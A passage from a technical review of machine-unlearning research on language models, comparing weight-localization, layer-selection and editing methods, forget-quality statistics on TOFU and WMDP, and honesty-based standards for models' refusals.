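|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random region did best on both scores with both models. The comparison is a little unfair to MemFlex and WAGLE, because Lee and colleagues had to adapt them to score whole value vectors. MemFlex was designed to select LoRA modules, and WAGLE to select individual weights.

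### Unlearning where the facts are known to be

The localization methods might have lost because they picked the wrong vectors. To remove that possibility, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the forget set was:

1. They fine-tuned all the weights on the retain set alone, which gave them a retrained reference model.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random from the whole model and trained only those on the forget set. Anything the model learned about the forgotten authors had to come from changes to these vectors.
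3. They unlearned the forget set by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

They repeated this with five random seeds and four losses: NPO, DPO with "I don't know" answers, RMU, and weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which gives more weight to tokens the model assigns high probability. None of the runs used a retention loss.

| Model and loss | Area: known region | Area: other region | Forget quality: known region | Forget quality: other region |
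|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | −10.00 | −10.33 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | −8.56 | −9.45 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | −13.60 | −13.26 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | −13.64 | −13.75 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.605 | 0.609 | −13.77 | −13.88 |
| OLMo, NPO | 0.639 | 0.638 | −14.33 | −14.19 |
| OLMo, DPO | 0.568 | 0.561 | −13.52 | −13.62 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.439 | 0.437 | −13.62 | −12.95 |

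The known region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the other region in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values alone wouldn't prove that the regions are equally good, but the areas for the two regions also never differed by more than 0.007. The choice of loss mattered far more, since switching from DPO to NPO on Llama raised the area by about 0.13.

The weighted sum suggests why. If the model learned a fact by changing v₁ by d, the output for a question about that fact shifted by m₁d. Changing v₂ by −(m₁/m₂)d cancels the shift without changing v₁. The cancellation is exact only for inputs with the same ratio m₁/m₂, but 10% of Llama's value vectors is about 1,400 per layer, which is enough to approximate it for many inputs at once.

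Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by training the vectors to make every feed-forward layer's output match the retrained model's. Vectors in the random region could reproduce those outputs about as well as vectors in the region where the facts had been added.

### What the experiment rules out

These results are strong evidence against the idea that unlearning must change the weights that store a fact, at least when the fact was learned in brief fine-tuning and the update is to feed-forward layers. They also make it less likely that a more accurate localization method would solve the problem, since knowing the exact location didn't help.

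The known region also directly tests whether changing the right weights protects other answers. Its areas range from 0.44 to 0.64, so in several runs the model lost answers it was meant to keep about as fast as those it was meant to forget. The vectors that held the forget set had also been trained on the retain set in step 1, and unlearning disturbed both.

However, the experiment compared regions of weights, whereas NSRU's projection restricts input directions, so the results above don't show how useful that restriction is.

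Both regions were also random samples from every layer, so the comparison can't show whether updating early layers works better than updating late ones. Lee and colleagues didn't update attention layers, and they left out retention losses because these could hide the effect of the region. No run came close to matching the retrained model. The best log forget-quality score was −8.56, far below the customary threshold of 0.05, which is −1.3 in base-10 logarithms or −3.0 in natural logarithms. The region might matter more for a method that gets closer to the retrained model.

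### Choosing whole layers

Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, argue that location does matter at the level of layers. Their method, FOM-UL, gives each layer a score:

score = ‖gradient of the forget loss‖ / (‖gradient of the retain loss‖ + ε)

A high score means that changing the layer strongly affects the forgotten answers and has relatively little effect on the retained ones. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. FOM-UL computes the scores once, before unlearning, and updates only the highest-scoring layers. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, the method adds the next layer and continues. Training raises the loss on the forget set, pushes the model's predictions on those examples away from the original model's, and lowers the loss on the retain set.

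The table compares layer choices on Llama 3.2 1B, using TOFU's world facts. Both scores measure word overlap from 0 to 10. Lower memorisation and higher utility are better.

| Layers updated | Remaining memorisation | Retained utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Highest-scoring layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Highest-scoring 4 | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Highest-scoring 8 | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| 12, including early layers | 1.28 | 2.80 |
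| Early layers only (4) | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| Chosen by FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.90 |

Updating only early layers removed little and did the most damage. This is evidence that depth matters, which Lee and colleagues couldn't test. But no run updated four randomly chosen later layers, so the gradient score may only steer the update away from the early ones. Changing few layers doesn't seem essential either, since updating 12 of the model's 16 layers lowered utility by only 0.1 points.

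FOM-UL's layer selection also improved results with existing losses. Over three runs on the same model, adding it to NPO cut memorisation from 2.06 to 1.58 and barely changed utility, which went from 2.36 to 2.34. Adding it to gradient ascent with a retention loss cut memorisation from 4.24 to 2.96 and raised utility from 2.07 to 2.42.

The score has a weakness, though, because it uses only the gradients' lengths, not their directions. Suppose that in one layer both gradients have length 4 and are at right angles. This layer scores 1, and a small step along the forget gradient hardly changes the retain loss. In another layer, the forget gradient has length 4, the retain gradient has length 2, and they point the same way. FOM-UL would choose this layer because it scores 2, even though the same step raises the retain loss.

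Ranjan and colleagues give another reason to concentrate the update. Developers often round a model's weights to 4 bits to save memory, and rounding can erase small changes. In FOM-UL, 5.6% of the updated weights moved by at least half a rounding step, compared with 0.7% for gradient ascent on the full model. But rounding to 4 bits still raised FOM-UL's memorisation score from 1.24 to 2.44. SURE, an earlier method that updates selected modules, scored 2.42 when combined with NPO, so FOM-UL lost the lead it had at full precision.

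The paper's published average scores for unlearning BBC news articles are identical to those for unlearning the Harry Potter books, for every method and on all four measures. Separate experiments on such different texts are unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so at least one set of results is probably a reporting error. This makes the paper weaker evidence than one would expect from its repeated runs.

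### Choosing weights by the predicted effect of the update

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, agree that storage is a poor guide but still think some regions are better than others. They taught Qwen2.5-7B a set of invented facts, storing each either in a LoRA adapter or in the model's own weights. Given one fact of each kind, a localization score would rank them correctly 98% of the time.

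They then used NPO to unlearn 36 facts in each of the two places. Unlearning worked better in the adapter for 35 of them, and the better place matched the storage location for only 17. If the facts were split evenly between the two places, the adapter's advantage alone would produce a match for about half of them, so the 17 matches don't show that storage and success are unrelated. The more informative result is that unlearning was easier in the adapter wherever the fact was stored. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding, although it compares two kinds of weights rather than two regions of the same kind.

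For choosing among value vectors, Qian and colleagues propose an Intervention Score:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the forgetting that a small step of the planned update would cause if it changed only that vector. R is the damage the same step would do on retained examples, P is the damage to other behaviour the developer wants to protect, and N is the change on neutral examples. The method estimates each quantity from the dot product of the update with the gradient on the corresponding examples, so unlike FOM-UL it accounts for direction. It selects weights by predicting which answers will change.

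On TOFU, with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, this careful selection barely beat choosing a region at random. Its overall score, forgetting minus collateral damage, was higher by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO, a variant that needs no reference model. It beat WAGLE by 0.136 with NPO and 0.298 with SimNPO. The random region also beat seven of the nine other selection methods, so the failure of localization on TOFU isn't limited to one laboratory's code.

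The result was different on LACUNA, a benchmark that tests how precisely methods locate knowledge. Here the researchers made OLMo 3 7B forget personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. The table shows the average overall score for a random region and four of the selection methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Region chosen by | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.11 | 1.04 |
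| WAGLE | 6.25 | 1.47 |
| MemFlex | 6.37 | 1.75 |
| Projected Causal | 6.54 | 1.33 |
| FILA | 5.36 | 1.61 |

Random selection came ninth out of ten with NPO and last with SimNPO, so the choice of region mattered. But the best region depended on the loss. Projected Causal fell from first with NPO to eighth with SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. If success depended mainly on changing the part of the model that stores a fact, the ranking should not change so much with the loss. LACUNA and TOFU differ in their data, models and other respects, so it is unclear why random selection did well on one and badly on the other.

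In separate runs on LACUNA, Qian and colleagues' full method was compared with three rivals for each loss, and it beat each rival in 8 to 12 of the 12 runs. But with the gradient difference loss, it scored 102.6 on average, while five methods with fixed regions scored higher, the highest being Projected Causal at 109.7. Most of that deficit came from questions about people's birth cities.

The full method can also revise the region during training. On TOFU, it stops at step 160 of 200 and briefly tests whether swapping 1% of the vectors helps. If the test looks promising, it finishes training with several different swaps, of up to 10%, and keeps the best result. The unchanged region is always one of the options, so revision can't lower the final score by which the method chooses. The gains were small:

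| LACUNA loss | Score after revision | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 6.194 | 0.002 |
| SimNPO | 1.777 | 0.008 |
| Gradient difference | 102.628 | 0.165 |

Nearly all of the method's lead with NPO and SimNPO therefore comes from the initial choice of vectors. There is little evidence so far that the best region shifts enough during training to justify searching for a new one.

### NSRU without its projection

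Ju and colleagues tested input directions more directly by removing one part of NSRU at a time on the task of forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors. One version replaced the projected LoRA adapters with ordinary ones. The comparison also includes TRU, the method based on reasoning traces. Extraction strength was zero in every row.

| Version | Match with replacement | Retain ROUGE | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
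| Full NSRU | 0.482 | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary LoRA, no projection | 0.356 | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Projection, no retention loss | 0.354 | 0.297 | 0.000 |
| Projection, no replacement response | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.603 |
| TRU | 0.350 | 0.465 | 0.485 |

Removing the projection lowered retain ROUGE by 0.061 and utility by 0.074, while removing the retention loss lowered them by 0.666 and 0.686. The projection alone didn't keep the model answering the retained questions, as it should have if the protected directions contained most of what those answers depend on. It therefore supplements the retention loss but can't replace it. Ju and colleagues didn't test a version with neither, which would show how much the projection protects by itself.

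Projection accounts for only about an eighth of NSRU's lead over TRU on retain ROUGE and a bit over a third of its lead on utility. NSRU also weights the retention loss more heavily, which may explain some of the rest. When Ju and colleagues raised NSRU's retention weight across the range they tested, retain ROUGE rose from 0.86 to 0.98, an increase about twice as large as the projection's effect.

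A higher weight might therefore close the gap for ordinary LoRA as well, but the same increase lowered the match with the replacement response from 0.52 to 0.38. Projection improved both retention and the match, which is the best evidence in its favour. This may be because it stops suppression from disturbing words needed for the refusal, though the experiments don't test this.

The version without a replacement response has the same two loss terms as gradient difference, but it kept a retain ROUGE of 0.916, whereas gradient difference scored zero in Ju and colleagues' main comparison. Projection is unlikely to explain most of that difference, because ordinary LoRA also did well. The use of adapters, the learning rate or the loss weights could each matter more.

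Changing fewer weights didn't help. With projected adapters on only one of the four kinds of attention matrix, retain ROUGE was between 0.920 and 0.960, slightly below the 0.963 with adapters on all four. Utility ranged from 0.663 to 0.704, compared with 0.686 for all four.

Ju and colleagues report one result for each version, with no repeated runs or error bars. The collapse without the retention loss is too large to be an accident of one run. The effect of projection, 0.061, is much smaller, and it is hard to say how much of it would remain with a different random seed.

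### Editing a fact into a refusal

Model editing methods also differ in how they keep changes local. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with four other editing methods, using refusals as the new answers. ROME and MEMIT locate a fact in particular feed-forward layers and change the weights there. GRACE and WISE instead limit which inputs an edit affects. GRACE keeps a list of edits and applies one when an input is close enough to it, while WISE stores edits in a copy of some of the weights and uses that copy for inputs that resemble the edits.

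The results below are for making Llama 2 7B forget 40 facts it knew from its original training. The scores measure word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. This overlap was 0.82 before unlearning. GPT-4 wrote the reworded questions.

| Method | Forget set | Forget set, reworded | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
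| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

ROME and MEMIT changed the weights that supposedly store the facts and ruined the model. GRACE left every other answer intact, but almost all the forgotten answers came back when the questions were reworded. An update can therefore be too local, changing the answers to the exact training questions but not to others that ask for the same fact. WISE has a milder form of this problem. It also keeps the original weights alongside an edited copy, so someone with access to the model could bypass the copy. AlphaEdit kept most of its advantage on these facts when the questions were reworded.

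That advantage doesn't hold everywhere. Li and colleagues combine forgetting and retention into one score by subtracting the forget-set overlap from 1 and adding the retain-set overlap. A perfect result is 2, and a model that is either unchanged or completely broken scores about 1. Applying this formula to all four of their settings gives:

| Setting | AlphaEdit | WISE | Gradient difference | DPO with "I don't know" |
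|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, known facts | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Mistral, known facts | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| Llama 2, invented contracts | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| Mistral, invented contracts | 1.07 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.06 |

Li and colleagues conclude that editing methods are strong baselines, especially for knowledge from a model's original training. But on their combined score, AlphaEdit and WISE led only on Llama 2. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the editing methods, because gradient difference used a retain set and they didn't.

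WISE produced better refusals. Twenty people rated its answers more trustworthy than those of AlphaEdit, DPO or gradient difference. AlphaEdit sometimes blocked the fact without producing a refusal. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the edited model replied "204 years ago." Having the model write a refusal in advance for each question, mentioning the question's subject, made the answers from WISE and AlphaEdit more relevant and their forgetting more robust to rewording.

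Li and colleagues also improved ROME and MEMIT by merging edits. Many questions can share one refusal, so they joined five questions into each edit, which reduced 80 edits to 16. The combined scores were then 1.62 for ROME and 1.63 for MEMIT, close to AlphaEdit's 1.64. Both methods had scored about 1.0 with 40 separate edits. Merging the questions doesn't change where ROME and MEMIT edit the model, so their earlier failure came from making too many separate changes in those places.

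## What should an unlearned model be compared with?

When Ju and colleagues made a model forget 5% of TOFU's authors, NPO was the only method to pass the benchmark's test of forgetting, with a forget quality of 0.088 compared with 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ for NSRU. But NSRU left the model far more useful, with a utility of 0.686 compared with 0.096 for NPO. Which method did better depends on what a successfully unlearned model should look like.

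One standard is the retrained reference model, which is trained without the data to be forgotten. If nobody can tell the two models' behaviour apart, then no trace of the data affects the unlearned model's behaviour, including traces that nobody thought to look for. A person who asks for deletion gets the result they would have had if the developer had never used their data.

The other standard is a response chosen in advance. The developer checks that the model gives this response to forget-set questions and answers everything else as usual. Yuan and colleagues argue that the actual output matters most because it is what users see. Outside artificial benchmarks, there is rarely a retrained model to compare with, and they add that nobody can predict how one would answer. But a model can give the chosen response every time and still hold the original answer, as NSRU did when Ju and colleagues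 trained it without suppression.

### What a forget-quality score means

Forget quality compares the two models' truth ratios (the probability of wrong answers relative to the right one) across the forget-set questions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes every possible cut-off, finds the share of questions below it for each model, and records the largest difference between the two shares, D. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. For n questions per model it is roughly

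p ≈ 2e^(−nD²)

The 5% split has 200 questions, so the published p-values can be converted back into gaps. The table uses the exact version of the formula. The values for the 10% split also fit a comparison of 200 questions, although that split contains 400.

| Model | Forget quality, 5% | Gap D, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Gap D, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.375 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.360 |
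| Gradient ascent | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 1.000 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 1.000 |
| RMU | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.335 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.370 |
| NPO | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.0021 | 0.185 |
| TRU | 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 0.995 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ | 0.955 |
| NSRU | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.265 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.320 |

The gaps are easier to interpret than the p-values. On the 5% split, NPO closed two thirds of the original gap and NSRU closed less than a third. On the 10% split, NPO closed about half and NSRU closed a ninth. No method passed on the 10% split.

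With 200 questions, the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of about 0.13. A smaller forget set makes the test easier to pass because it provides less evidence of a difference. On the 1% split, which has 40 questions, NSRU's gap of 0.265 would give a p-value of about 0.12, so NSRU would pass.

A low score can also come from too much forgetting. For gradient ascent and TRU, the gap from the retrained model is far larger than it was before unlearning, so leftover knowledge is unlikely to be the cause. Training must have moved their truth ratios well away from those of both the original and retrained models. NSRU's p-value doesn't show whether it forgot too little or too much.

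Small changes to a method can greatly alter this score. When Ju and colleagues removed NSRU's projection, the gap grew from 0.265 to 0.995, although extraction strength was zero in both cases. When they used adapters on three of the four attention matrices instead of all four, the gap was 0.43, which is worse than before unlearning.

### Why refusals do badly on this test

A model that had never seen Hsiao Yun-Hwa's data would guess at the father's profession, so a model that always refuses behaves differently by design. This difference can reveal whose data the developer removed. Suppose a model refuses 95% of questions about people on a deletion list and 5% of questions about everybody else, and one name in a thousand is on the list. If refusals are independent, someone who asks three questions about a person and gets three refusals can infer an 87% chance that the person is on the list.

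Some target-guided methods have this problem more than others. In tests of the unlearning depth score, AltPO, which trains the model to give plausible alternative answers, came close to a retrained model on privacy, while plain refusal training scored zero.

Forget quality doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. Suppose the right answer and the wrong ones are equally long and all begin with "The father of". If refusal training cuts the probability of "The" from 0.97 to 0.005, every answer becomes 194 times less likely, so the truth ratio stays the same. NSRU without suppression is close to this case. It reproduced its refusals well, but its forget quality was 3.1 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to a gap of 0.365, almost the same as before unlearning.

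To pass the forget-quality test, a method has to change how likely the right answer is relative to the wrong ones until it matches the retrained model's level. NSRU's objective doesn't set that level. Its suppression term keeps lowering the original answer's probability, and its replacement term applies to a different sentence, so a good forget-quality score would be partly luck.

### Matching a model that makes things up

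Yuan and colleagues question whether the retrained model should be the standard. They took a model fine-tuned on TOFU without the forget set and had GPT-4o compare its replies to forget-set questions with the correct answers. A reply counted as a hallucination if it answered the question directly and contradicted the facts, but not if it admitted ignorance. They found that 74% of the replies were hallucinations.

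An unlearned model that matches the retrained one perfectly would therefore invent facts about most of the people it was supposed to forget. Yuan and colleagues see a legal risk in this. A person who has requested deletion can't tell whether a wrong answer is a side effect of unlearning or an ordinary error. If others believe the wrong answer, that person may have to correct it by publishing the true facts, which defeats the purpose of the request.

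This objection is strong in the case of real people, but the 74% figure may not carry over to other models. Fine-tuning on TOFU trains a model on thousands of short, confident answers about obscure authors, which probably teaches it to answer any question of that kind. A commercial model trained to admit ignorance might do so more often if it were retrained without the data. The standard of matching a retrained model would then favour "I don't know" over a guess.

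Yuan and colleagues also show that forget quality can be high when the replies are useless. They tracked their own maximum-entropy method on the 10% split, using the question about the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents:

| Passes through the data | Forget quality | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ | The original answer, word for word |
| 2 | 0.29 | Random fragments of words |
| 3 | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Random fragments in several scripts |
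| 4 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹³ | Random fragments in several scripts |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Random fragments in several scripts |

After two passes, the model comfortably met the usual threshold, but its output was nonsense. Yuan and colleagues explain that the probability of the forgotten answers fell below the retrained model's level at about that point and kept falling. The model recited the answer after one pass and produced gibberish after four, yet its scores at those two points are almost the same.

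Their other example is less convincing. With NPO on the 1% split, forget quality peaked at 0.92 after nine passes, but the original answer could still be inferred from 27.5% of the replies, and the average word overlap with the correct answers was 0.42. Yuan and colleagues call this insufficient unlearning. Yet they report an overlap of 0.41 for the retrained model, which is the standard for unlearning, so NPO's result was very close to it.

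The 27.5% should also be compared with a retrained model's rate, because a retrained model guesses some answers correctly. In the *Leak@k* tests, a smaller retrained model did so in 17% of single replies. The difference between NPO's rate and the retrained model's is how much NPO left behind, and that difference may be small. Someone who wants the right answer never to appear will still object to all 27.5%, including the lucky guesses.

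### Honesty as a standard

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, propose a more specific version of the second standard. Earlier work on language models defined honesty as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and expressing them consistently. Gu and colleagues apply this definition to unlearning, so that an honest unlearned model should keep its abilities and its honesty on retained material, and should admit that it doesn't know the answers to forget-set questions, however the user phrases them.

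They call a reply to a forget-set question dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact or invents a substitute. A refusal is also dishonest if the model abandons it when the user rewords the question or gently presses. By this definition, the retrained model, which is the ideal under the other standard, was dishonest when it called Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father a makeup artist. Methods that train the model to give a plausible false answer, such as AltPO, also fail.

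Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta and WMDP's biology material. Gu and colleagues posed about 1,200 open-ended questions and counted refusals. After each refusal, they asked the model whether it was really sure it didn't know, allowing only "yes" or "no". They counted the refusal as stable if the model replied "yes" or refused again.

| Method | Refused at first (%) | Still refused after the follow-up (%) |
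|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Maximum entropy | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4 | 26.2 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 |

BLUR is a variant of RMU that treats forgetting and retention as two nested optimisation problems instead of adding their losses together. Neither method trains the model to give a particular replacement answer, and both rarely led to refusals on their own. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description of the drug. This is more dangerous than gibberish because a user may believe it.

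ReVa is Gu and colleagues' own method. It works like RMU, but replaces the random direction with one associated with admitting ignorance. To find it, the researchers gave the RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular stranger has in his brain, and averaged its internal vectors just before it replied. Training then minimises

‖h(x) − c·r‖²

where h(x) is the vector for a hazardous text at one layer, r is the averaged refusal vector and c is a constant. A retention term protects other text. This makes ReVa a target-guided method whose target is an internal state instead of a sentence. Training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for "I don't know" fine-tuning.

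ReVa worked only on a model that had already been through RMU or a similar method. When Gu and colleagues applied it to the original Zephyr, accuracy on hazardous biology stayed at about 65% and the model refused only about 2% of questions. Even after RMU, the refusal rate fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds of natural follow-up questions.

The yes-or-no follow-up is a rather crude test. It counts "No" as abandoning the refusal, even though the user learns nothing from it and the answer may be short for "No, I don't know". A low score therefore shows that the model's wording is inconsistent, but not whether the knowledge is recoverable.

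### Choosing "I don't know" from a list

Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test is better designed. They added "I don't know" as a fifth and final option to WMDP's questions, and models suppressed with NPO and similar methods chose it very often. When they replaced that option's text with "I like the weather in California", one 8-billion-parameter model suppressed with NPO chose it in 71.1% of cases, compared with 71.0% for "I don't know". The model was avoiding the first four letters regardless of the fifth option's text, so its choice of "I don't know" was not an admission of ignorance.

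They then moved the extra option to a random position for each question. Random guessing would select it 20% of the time.

| Model | Chose "I don't know" (%) | Chose the weather sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| "I don't know" training with answer preservation | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| RMU | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| Gradient difference | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| NPO | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| SimNPO | 20.8 | 19.9 |

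Every unlearned model chose the irrelevant sentence about the weather almost as often as "I don't know". The model without unlearning showed the clearest preference for "I don't know", even though it had the most knowledge. This is good evidence that a high rate of "I don't know" can be an accident of formatting. The control takes almost no effort to run.

ReVa doesn't solve this problem. When "I don't know" was the last option, the ReVa model chose it in fewer than 10% of cases, even though it refused 61% of open-ended questions on the same subject. Its tendency to refuse hadn't carried over from open-ended to multiple-choice questions, a weakness that Gu and colleagues acknowledge.

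### Is "I don't know" true?

Whether a refusal is honest also depends on what remains in the weights. Gu and colleagues tested Yuan and colleagues' "I don't know" training with answer preservation on an 8-billion-parameter model, which their paper calls Llama 3 in one place and Qwen3 in another. Accuracy on hazardous biology barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.7%. The model refused 15% of open-ended questions, and about a third of those refusals held up in the follow-up, so its claims not to know something were often false.

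However, the refusals in their training data included statements such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." This can be true of a model that knows the answer, since it doesn't claim ignorance. Gu and colleagues' automatic detector counts both "I don't know" and "unable to answer" as refusals, so their refusal rate doesn't distinguish false claims of ignorance from truthful refusals to disclose.

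Some replacement answers are accurate only if the model no longer holds the fact. TOFU's "I'm not informed on that subject" is one of these, so a developer who uses it needs evidence from inside the model, such as the unlearning depth score. Plain refusal training scored about 0.25 out of 1 on that measure, so its claims of ignorance are mostly untrue. NSRU's response about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father states that family information "should not be disclosed" and offers to discuss literature. That response is accurate whether or not the father's occupation, "civil engineer", is still in the weights.

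A truthful refusal still reveals that there is something to withhold. This does little harm when the question is about weapons, since everyone expects a refusal, but when it is about a private person, the refusal may reveal the deletion request. A developer could hide individual requests by making the model refuse questions about anyone's family, but it would then also refuse questions it was supposed to keep answering.

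### One method, two verdicts on retention

A method can also seem to preserve a model's other abilities on one measure but not on another. Liao and colleagues report that TRU lowered retention quality on WMDP by only 3.9%. Ju and colleagues also applied TRU to Zephyr-7B-beta, and the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.28, just above chance, after biology unlearning. Both groups used MMLU questions, so the subject matter of the test doesn't explain the difference.

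Liao and colleagues' retention score averages three of the language-model judge's grades for written answers:

| Model, WMDP biology | Readability | Specificity | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 5.53 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 4.21 |
| TRU | 7.13 | 2.56 | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| RMU | 7.15 | 6.42 | 5.86 | 6.48 |

TRU's average hardly changed because a large gain in readability offset a 26% fall in specificity and a 21% fall in logic. TRU trains the model on fluent reasoning, so its prose may well have improved while its answers got worse, and better prose isn't evidence that the model retained its knowledge. RMU's scores are stranger still, since they imply that unlearning made the model's answers to unrelated questions much better. The grades evidently depend on the style of an answer as well as the knowledge behind it.

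Ju and colleagues' figure may also be misleading. MMLU tests commonly compare the probabilities of the option letters straight after the question. If theirs did, the TRU model had no chance to reason first, and its accuracy could fall even if its knowledge was intact.

RMU's original results already suggested that Ju and colleagues' training was unusually destructive. Gu and colleagues' MMLU scores for three of the same methods point the same way. They used the same base model and versions that other researchers had published:

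| MMLU accuracy (%) | Ju and colleagues, biology run | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Gradient difference | 26.9 | 42.6 |
| NPO | 23.3 | 43.7 |
| RMU | 23.0 | 57.5 |
| TRU | 28.0 | not tested |

Every method that both groups tested did much worse in Ju and colleagues' experiments than in Liao and colleagues', and the same settings may have hurt TRU's results. TRU's accuracy on hazardous biology was 26% in Ju and colleagues' experiments and 33% in Liao and colleagues', which suggests the two groups trained noticeably different models.

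The harm TRU does on WMDP therefore probably lies between the two headline figures. The falls in specificity and logic are a better guide than the average, though RMU's odd grades are a reason not to rely on them too much. On TOFU, where the original model had much higher grades, the comparable average fell from 8.13 to 5.47 after TRU was used to remove 1% of the authors, and to 4.90 after 5%. These are drops of about a third and two fifths, though Liao and colleagues describe them as slight.
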